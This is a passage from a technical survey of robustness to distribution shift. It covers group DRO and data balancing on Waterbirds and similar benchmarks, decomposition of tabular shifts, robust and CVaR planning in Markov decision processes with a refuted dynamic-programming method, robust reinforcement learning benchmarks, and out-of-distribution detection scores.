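3. Adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss, with a step proportional to the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta_q = 0.5$, one update for each group changes the weights to 0.38 and 0.62, and a second round changes them to 0.27 and 0.73 if the losses stay the same. The model then learns mostly from the second group until that group's loss falls. The extra calculation adds less than 5% to the training time.

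### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 3,498 landbirds appear on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds appear on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. The useful measure is therefore *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

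They also used two existing data sets. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions. The figures below are worst-group accuracies on test data, in per cent.

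| Data set | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI, although it did help on Waterbirds. A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so every group's training loss is close to zero. The adversary then has no high-loss group to emphasise, and the ERM solution is already nearly optimal for group DRO. The errors appear only on new images, because the network has memorised the rare birds without learning what distinguishes them.

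Stopping early, or penalising large weights much more heavily than usual, prevents the network from fitting all the training data, so improving accuracy on one group can reduce it on another. ERM fits the rare group poorly because error on that group adds little to the average loss, which is why its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7%. Group DRO maintains accuracy on the rare group, but its average accuracy was one to three percentage points lower than ERM's.

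Small groups still generalise worse than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. In models trained on Waterbirds with a heavy penalty on large weights, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

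### Balancing the data instead

A simpler remedy is to give every group the same total weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues tried this and found it slightly worse than group DRO on the two image tasks and much worse on MultiNLI. They also proved that some fixed set of weights reproduces the group DRO solution when the loss is convex, but that such weights may not exist for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

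Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 50 random settings for each method and five runs of each setting. Their simplest method discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO, a difference within the margin of error. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% for discarding and 80.5% for group DRO over four data sets, the fourth being CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. Discarding was about seven times faster.

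Almost all of group DRO's remaining advantage came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Negation words appear in only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs, and balancing the groups by discarding examples would remove more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the nature of this data set explains the exception, but did not test this.

The ordinary baseline changed even more, from 63.7% on Waterbirds for Sagawa and colleagues' best ERM model to 85.5% for well-tuned ERM. Much of the apparent benefit of robust training on this task therefore came from comparing it with a weaker baseline. Idrissi and colleagues chose all their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set. Without those labels, average worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. They concluded that group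 labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Finding the neglected examples without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used the mistakes of an ordinary model as a substitute. Their method trains a first model by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$. It then trains a second model from the beginning on the loss

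$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of times each mistake counts. The first model has to stop early, because a fully trained one would make no mistakes on the training data. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each mistake with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mixture of groups mattered more than the particular images.

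Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% with ERM, 86.7% with Just Train Twice and 91.4% with group DRO. Across four data sets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average. Training on CVaR, which also emphasises high losses without group labels, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. CVaR training reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, and the rare birds kept dropping out of the selection.

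Just Train Twice still needs some group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, the Waterbirds figure dropped to 62.5%. Using 119 labelled validation images was enough to avoid this drop, but half that number gave only 76.0%. In Idrissi and colleagues' later comparison, Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for well-tuned ERM and 76.2% for simply balancing the classes.

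### Group robustness in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers were applying group DRO to language and speech models, where the choice of groups is less obvious than in Waterbirds. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's practice problems into bins by difficulty, because easy or frequent problems can otherwise dominate the average. Annotators no longer need to name a misleading feature, but bad data becomes a problem again. A bin of problems with wrong answer keys would have a high loss, so it could be given more weight.

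*RobustDebias* (2026) applies DRO to social bias in language models and groups sentences by the kind of people they mention, such as those with gendered language or religious terms. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses the worst-group objective in private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) limits the adversary by subtracting a penalty from its objective, equal to $\lambda$ times the relative entropy between the group weights and equal weights. As with the decision rule for misspecified models, the adversary's best choice is then to make each group's weight proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. For losses of 0.2 and 1.2, $\lambda = 1$ gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, while $\lambda = 5$ gives 0.45 and 0.55. A group whose loss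 stays high regardless of training therefore does not take all the weight.

Theory covers much simpler models than these. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives guarantees for a single neuron when the labels may be arbitrarily wrong. It leaves for future work whether its group reweighting can compete with the methods already used to set the mixture of sources in language-model pretraining.

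### Where natural shifts come from

The makers of Waterbirds knew which groups would matter because they had created the shift. Most designers lack this knowledge. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies shifts between real places and years in five tabular data sets, three from the US census and two about traffic. It compares 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

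To find out why accuracy fell, they used a decomposition by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. We can compare the relation of outcome to input only for inputs that occur in both places. The method therefore defines a shared distribution of inputs, which is large only where the training density $p$ and the target density $q$ are both large:

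$$s(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Let $\ell_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ if outcomes follow the training relation, and $\ell_Q(x)$ the same for the target relation. The change in loss splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_Q] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\ell_P] - \mathbb{E}_p[\ell_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\ell_Q] - \mathbb{E}_s[\ell_P]}_{Y|X} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_Q] - \mathbb{E}_s[\ell_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

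Suppose 80% of the people in the training data are young and 80% of those in the target data are old. The error rates are 10% for the young and 20% for the old under the training relation, and 15% and 30% under the target relation. The error rate is 12% on the training data. It rises to 15% on the shared distribution, which is half young and half old, then to 22.5% when the target relation replaces the training relation, and to 27% on the target data. The change of relation adds 7.5 points, so half of the 15-point increase is due to Y|X shift.

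Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of training and target data in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. They attribute about 80% of these mainly to Y|X shift, although another passage of the same paper puts the share with more than half of the drop due to Y|X shift at 87.2%. These are the settings they examined most closely:

| Prediction | Training → target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | $R^2$ |
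|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
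| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The team created the last shift artificially, by resampling, because covariate shift was so rare in the natural ones. The $R^2$ column measures how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the target, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relation. It is high only in the two settings where changes in the inputs dominate. In the other settings, choosing the model that is most accurate on the training population is a poor way to find the best one for the target.

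Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most Y|X shifts in tabular data. They expect such shifts to be less common in photographs and text, which usually contain most of what a person needs to give the right answer. Their percentages for tabular data therefore should not be applied to language models.

### Did robust training help?

The DRO methods did well in three of the seven settings and badly in the others, and their results varied widely with the configuration. Methods that balance the data did not clearly improve on XGBoost, the standard tree-based program they were built on. Tree-based methods were competitive on the target data in six settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods between the original population and the target data. Their advantage probably came from fitting the original population better.

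This comparison was somewhat unfair to DRO, which ran on neural networks while the strongest competing methods used trees. The DRO methods also had no information about the target. Tuning them on labelled data from Puerto Rico instead of California notably improved their accuracy in Puerto Rico, but it did the same for the tree-based methods.

In the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, based on about 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong found that the type of model affected accuracy on the target far more than the ambiguity set did. One likely reason DRO helped so little is that its worst cases were unrealistic. The worst-case distribution it constructed from Californian data did not resemble any real state. Training tree-based models on such a distribution improved the result in the worst of 50 target states, but greatly reduced accuracy over the states as a whole.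 Even for a designer who cares only about the worst state, Namkoong found DRO unreliable.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. They chose only tasks on which good ordinary models lost accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 for predicting students' answers at new schools. No method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some robust methods had a smaller drop, but they were less accurate on the original population. For example, a model that falls from 76% to 74% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 85% to 75%, but it is less accurate on both populations.

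In TableShift, accuracy before and after the shift rose together, with a correlation of 0.81, which seems to contradict the census study. But Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks, and a task that is hard before the shift is usually hard after it. In the census study, Liu and colleagues compared models within a single shift, as a designer choosing a model would. TableShift also links larger drops in accuracy to larger changes in how common each outcome is, but methods designed for label shift did not reduce these drops.

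### Choosing a remedy

Under Y|X shift, there may be no model that predicts well in every population. Suppose a graduate in a management job earns more than $50,000 with probability 0.8 in California and 0.4 in Puerto Rico. A classifier that uses only education and occupation must give the same answer in both places. "Yes" is right 80% of the time in California and 40% in Puerto Rico, while "no" is right 20% and 60% of the time. A rule that maximizes worst-case accuracy chooses "yes", because its lower accuracy is 40% rather than 20%. A model trained only on Californians would make the same choice.

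Adding a missing variable can help where a new training objective cannot. Liu and colleagues used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the Californian and Puerto Rican data differed most. These were largely graduates in business, legal and teaching jobs. Such jobs depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. In Dietterich's terms, this brought an unmodelled phenomenon into the model. The same variable made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

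When adding a variable isn't possible, collecting labels where the relation between features and outcome has changed can still help. Adding data on 250 Puerto Ricans from the group that the tree had identified helped more than adding data on 250 chosen at random. Zeng's 2024 doctoral thesis also found that a few labels from the target help under Y|X shift when combined with a language model's numerical representations of the table's rows.

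Each of the three parts of the decomposition requires a different response. If the first dominates, the training data contain too few of the harder cases, and reweighting them may be enough. If the second dominates, the model needs new variables or fresh labels. If the third dominates, the target population includes kinds of people who were rare or absent in training, and fixing this requires collecting and labelling examples of them.

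But this diagnosis needs labelled data from the target, which a designer may not have before deployment. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends DRO for this situation, using the example of predicting which customers will leave a company. This is reasonable when the designer knows what is likely to change, such as the proportions of known groups. Otherwise the choice of a robust method is a guess, and in the census and traffic data, robust methods chosen this way did no better overall than ordinary training.

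## Acting on an uncertain model of the environment

A classifier's answer does not change the next photograph it receives. A robot's action does change the situation in which it must act next, so one error in its model can affect a whole chain of decisions. The standard mathematical description of such a chain is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of:

- a set of states $s$, such as the possible positions of a robot
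- a set of actions $a$
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. If $V(s)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards from state $s$ under the best policy, it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

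$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big\}$$

A planner can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce it to less than 1% of its initial size. When the planner cannot do this calculation directly, it can use *reinforcement learning* to search for a good policy by trial and error, often in a simulator.

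### The robust Bellman equation

The transition probabilities usually come from limited data or a simplified simulator. A *robust* MDP replaces them with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

If the set has the right structure, the adversary's choice fits inside the Bellman equation:

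$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big\}$$

Suppose a gamble yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always yields 7. The gamble's expected reward is 8, so an ordinary planner takes it. If the probability may be as low as 0.6, the gamble's lowest expected reward is 6, so a robust planner takes the safe action. On average, the robust planner earns 1 less than the ordinary planner if the probability is 0.8, and 1 more if it is 0.6.

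This is possible because of *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of its other choices. With two uncertain probabilities, each in its own interval, the permitted pairs fill a rectangle. Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* that the robust equation then has a unique solution, repeated passes approach it at the same rate as before, and some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

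Rectangularity can also make the planner guard against combinations of conditions that cannot occur together. Suppose a boat makes a delivery and returns in a steady current of unknown direction. It is on time with probability 0.9 on the leg with the current and 0.6 on the leg against it, so both legs are on time with probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ whichever way the current flows. A rectangular set lets the adversary reverse the current at the halfway point, so the worst case is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The gap widens on longer trips, because the adversary can choose the worst conditions at every step.

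For small ambiguity sets, Wang and Zhang avoid searching for the worst case. If the set contains every distribution within relative entropy $\delta$ of the estimate $P_0$, then

$$\min_{P} \mathbb{E}_P[V] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V] - \sqrt{2\delta}\;\mathrm{SD}_{P_0}(V)$$

where SD is the standard deviation. The gamble has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, and a set that just reaches a probability of 0.6 has $\delta \approx 0.105$. The formula gives 6.17, close to the exact 6. A learning system can estimate the mean and the standard deviation from single observed transitions, which makes the method cheap. The convergence proof requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\delta}) < 1$, however, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ this limits $\delta$ to about 0.006. Wang and Zhang report that the method often works for much larger values.

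### A gambler and a frozen lake

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) presents a robust version of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in programs that play chess and Go. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state, concentrating on the promising ones. The robust version replaces the average over next states with the worst case in an ambiguity set. This takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps for $n$ possible next states, compared with $n$ for an average.

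One test was the gambler's problem, in which a player tries to reach a target sum through a series of bets, each won with probability $p$. Each planner assumed one value of $p$ and was tested on other values. When the standard planner assumed a $p$ of at least 0.5, it made a single large bet and did very badly if the true odds were lower. The robust planners tended to make several smaller bets and had steadier results, which Dam and colleagues attribute to smaller bets preserving capital.

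The arithmetic of the game suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose that a winning bet pays an amount equal to the stake. A player who has half of the target and stakes everything succeeds with probability $p$. Staking a quarter of the target each time succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.69, better than 0.6, but at $p = 0.4$ it is 0.31, worse than 0.4. Smaller bets therefore help only when the odds are good. A planner using $p = 0.6$ should still have chosen them, so its single large bet probably resulted from a failure of the search as well as from trusting the model.

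The same doubt applies to a second test, Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid with hazards and each move may fail. These are the success rates, in per cent, of planners that assumed a 30% chance of failure per move:

| True chance of failure | Standard | Total variation set | χ² set | Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

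In the middle row the model is correct, so an exact standard planner would find the best policy, or one very close to it, and a robust planner could hardly do better. But the standard search succeeded only 10% of the time, while a robust search succeeded 35% of the time. Much of that gain must therefore have come from something other than protection against a wrong model.

### An adversary with a budget for the whole journey

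Rectangular sets let everything go wrong at once. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, studied an adversary who has to spread its interference over the whole sequence of steps. At step $t$ it multiplies the probability of moving from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ by a factor $\delta_t(s_t \mid s_{t-1})$, and the probabilities must still add up to 1. Along every possible path, the product of the factors must stay within a budget $\eta$:

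$$\delta_1(s_1 \mid s_0)\,\delta_2(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots\delta_T(s_T \mid s_{T-1}) \;\le\; \eta$$

Write $C$ for the total cost and $\hat P$ for the altered probabilities. Chow and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C) = \max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[C]$$

A policy that minimises the average cost of the worst fraction $1/\eta$ of cases therefore also minimises the expected cost against this adversary.

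If a trip uses two trains, each independently an hour late with probability 0.1, the expected delay is 0.2 hours. Among the worst 10% of trips, one in ten has two delays and the rest have one, so the CVaR is 1.1 hours. An adversary with a budget of 10 can make the first delay certain by multiplying its probability by 10. This uses the whole budget, so the second train is still late with probability 0.1 and the expected delay is again 1.1 hours. A rectangular adversary that could use a factor of 10 at each step would make both trains late every time, for a total delay of 2 hours.

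The budget suits occasional errors better than a constant bias. If ten trains in a row are each late with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the probability that all ten are late rises by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, far beyond a budget of 10. The theorem's guarantee then doesn't apply, although the CVaR (2.85 hours) happens to exceed the true expected delay of 2 hours. Like other adversaries that only reweight probabilities, this one cannot produce transitions that have probability zero under the model.

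### A planning method that gives the wrong answer

Chow and colleagues also offered a way to find the best policy, and this part of their paper turned out to be wrong. Their method is a *dynamic programme*, which works out values state by state as the Bellman equation does. It needs an extra variable because the worst 10% of whole trips is not the worst 10% of each leg. In the train example, we can take the worst 10% to be the trips on which the first train is late. After a late first train, the relevant fraction is then all the trips that remain, and after a punctual one it is none of them. The programme therefore tracks a risk level $y$ along with the state:

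$$V(s,y) = \min_a \Big\{ C(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\big) \Big\}$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the cost of one step and $\xi(s')$ is the adversary's factor, at most $1/y$. A single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting state and risk level. Other researchers built on it for years, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

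Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, refuted it with an example with only one decision. A fair coin puts the agent in state 1 or state 2. State 2 pays 10. In state 1 the agent can accept 0 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The agent tries to maximize its average reward over the worst half of cases.

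If the agent plays safe, it gets 0 in half of the cases and 10 in the rest, so the worst half averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of cases where it gets −50 and another 30% where it gets 10, so it averages −14. The best achievable result is 0, but the programme's answer is 4.

To see why, let $w$ be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. The safe policy is then worth $10 - 10w$, and gambling is worth the larger of $10 - 60w$ and $90w - 50$. In the real problem the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. It chooses $w = 1$ against the safe policy, for a value of 0, and $w = 0.4$ against the gamble, for −14. The programme reverses this order, so the agent responds to the adversary. Choosing $w = 1$ would now be a mistake for the adversary, because the agent would switch to the gamble and expect 40. The adversary does best with $w = 0.6$,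 where both policies are worth 4. If $\theta_\pi(w)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ against $w$,

$$\max_\pi \min_w \theta_\pi(w) = 0 \;<\; \min_w \max_\pi \theta_\pi(w) = 4$$

The error can also lead to a bad choice. In another example by Hau and colleagues, state 1 offers three actions. The programme computes a value of 100 for two of them, though their true value is 0, so it selects one of these and never the third, which is worth 50. Hau and colleagues showed that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that a finer grid of risk levels does not help.

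*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure by following the risk level through the three-action example. The programme's policy takes action 2 in state 1 if the risk level there is 0.5 or less, and action 1 otherwise. The programme's adversary leaves the coin fair, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes action 2. The worst half of this policy's outcomes actually consists of all the cases that go through state 1. To reproduce it, the adversary would have to double the probability of state 1, but this would raise the risk level there to 1, where the policy takes action 1. The programme therefore never evaluates the doubled probability together with action 2, which is the true worst case for an agent that takes action 2.

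Godbout and Durand proved that the programme's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR of reward. The two are equal only when some true worst case is consistent with the risk levels at which the policy takes its actions. This condition always holds for policies that ignore the risk level, so the method evaluates them correctly.

Godbout and Durand also showed that no algorithm can produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting risk level. In the three-action example, the best actions for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively, but the risk level on reaching state 1 is 0.5 in every case. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would have to take three different actions in the same situation. They therefore advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

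An older method, which writes the CVaR of the total reward as a maximum over a threshold $t$, remains valid. Choosing the policy and choosing $t$ are both maximisations, so their order does not matter. For a fixed $t$, the planner only has to minimise the average shortfall of the total reward below $t$, which ordinary planning methods can do if each state includes the reward collected so far. The planner then repeats this for other values of $t$. However, the running total can take a great many values, which makes the problem much larger.

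The equivalence between CVaR and a limited adversary also remains valid, because it concerns the evaluation of a given policy. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses this equivalence in a training method that avoids the flawed programme. The method trains a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of states, actions and rewards, steers it towards sequences with low total reward, and trains the policy on those sequences. In simulated robots with altered physics, it did better than the methods the paper compared it with.

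### Varied and hostile simulators

Engineers who train robots in simulation often use a simpler method called *domain randomisation*:

1. Choose the physical quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as mass and friction, and a range for each.
2. At the start of a training episode, draw a value for each quantity from its range.
3. Let the policy control the simulated robot with these values.
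4. Adjust the policy to raise its reward, and repeat with new values.

If $D$ is the distribution of the drawn values $z$, and $J(\pi; z)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when the simulator uses them, the method solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[J(\pi; z)]$$

Domain randomisation optimises average performance across the simulated environments, not worst-case performance. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine floors out of ten and 0 on the most slippery, while another scores 80 on all ten. Domain randomisation would select the first, which averages 90, and a worst-case method would select the second. Foffano and colleagues add that randomised training may fall short outside the chosen ranges. It also does not prepare a policy for quantities that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulator has no rugs, a robot trained on floors of every friction has had no practice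 with a loose rug.

*Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the random draws with a second learning system that pushes the robot:

1. Train the robot's policy for a while against the current adversary.
2. Hold the policy fixed, and train the adversary to apply forces, up to a set limit, that reduce the robot's reward.
3. Return to the first step with the improved adversary.

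The robot then gets most of its practice in the situations it currently handles worst. The method needs a simulator in which an adversary can apply such forces. Because the adversary's training is imperfect, a policy that resists it may still have a weakness that the adversary did not find. In other versions, the adversary falsifies the robot's sensor readings instead of pushing it.

### A comparison of 17 methods

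Researchers usually tested these methods on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) put 17 robust and 6 standard methods into one software library and tested them under 273 disturbance settings. The disturbances affected the physics, sensors, actions, rewards, timing, and the appearance or goal of the task.

The broadest comparison covered 14 robust and 6 standard methods in 220 settings, with simulated tasks in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Scores were rescaled so that fixed reference results for each task count as 0 and 100. Both groups scored lower as disturbances grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels to 5.1 at the most severe. This lead does not reflect only the effect of robust training, because a method's score also depends on the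 ordinary learning algorithm it extends.

The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Domain randomisation led under changed physics, as intended, but also under delays. ATLA-SA, which was trained against false sensor readings, led under altered actions as well as altered observations. Robust methods that kept interacting with a simulator generally outperformed their ordinary versions by a wider margin than those that learned from fixed recordings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recordings contained too few of the tested conditions, and that the cautious updates used by methods that learn from recordings may also limit their gains.

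Because real robots often face several disturbances at once, Chen and colleagues took the strongest method of each kind and tested it under combined disturbances on two tasks, a one-legged hopping robot and an arm that pushes an object to a goal. Both methods scored less than half of what they had without disturbances, and the combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did. Of the single disturbances, changed physics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delays alone reduced the hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall over. Moving the goal reduced the arm's score by about a quarter.

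Robots could also score highly while exceeding their safety limits. On a task with a drawer, domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that penalises actions with uncertain safety, both reached 99.6% performance. SPiDR kept the strain on the robot's joints within the permitted budget in 84% of episodes, but domain randomisation did so in none.

Chen and colleagues also tested a large robot policy, separate from the 17 robust methods, that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They fine-tuned it to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity tested, but only 0.33 under the strongest blurring of its images. The two kinds of change have no common scale, so these results do not show that blur is always worse than changed gravity. Even among changes to the images, the size of the change did not reliably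 predict the harm. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect.

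## Recognising individual inputs unlike the training data

Robust training prepares a system for conditions that its designers could describe or simulate. For other conditions, they can check each input to decide whether the model should answer. This is *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which flags individual inputs that do not come from the training distribution. When the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, researchers also call it open-set recognition or open-category detection.

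The usual arrangement, which Dietterich sketched in his address, has three steps:

1. Compute an anomaly score $A(x)$ for the input $x$, with higher values for stranger inputs.
2. Compare the score with a threshold $\tau$.
3. If $A(x) > \tau$, reject the input. Otherwise, let the classifier name it.

### Four common scores

A neural classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, its *features*. For each known class $k$ it then computes a weighted sum of the features, $\ell_k = w_k \cdot z$, called the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

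$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Most detectors use one of these three quantities.

| Score | Formula for $A(x)$ | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $-\max_k p_k$ | The classifier prefers no class strongly |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k \ell_k$ | No class has much evidence in its favour |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$ | The features are far from the average of every class |
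| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\min_i\, d(z, z_i)$ | The features are far from those of every training example |

Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, and $z_i$ are the features of training example $i$. The covariance matrix rescales the distance, so a gap of 3 in a feature with standard deviation 1 adds 9 to the Mahalanobis score, while the same gap in an uncorrelated feature with standard deviation 3 adds 1.

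The first two scores can give different results because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, an image with logits of 12 and 8 and an image with logits of 5 and 1 both give the preferred class a probability of 98.2%. The maximum logit is 12 for the first image and 5 for the second, so the second looks stranger only by that score.

### Comparing detectors

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs rejected. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

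$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(A(x_{\text{novel}}) > A(x_{\text{familiar}})) + \tfrac12 P(A(x_{\text{novel}}) = A(x_{\text{familiar}}))$$

If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two novel ones score 3 and 5, the novel input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, compared scores on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. He trained a network on 80 classes, tested it on equal numbers of images from those classes and from the other 20, and averaged the results over five choices of the 20.

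| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the softmax probabilities | 0.68 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.68 |
| Isolation forest, on the features | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor, on the features | 0.44 |

The last two are classical anomaly detectors. An *isolation forest* splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, since outliers take fewer. The *local outlier factor* compares a point's distance to its neighbours with their distances to their own neighbours. Both work well on ordinary tables of measurements, but here one did no better than guessing and the other did worse.

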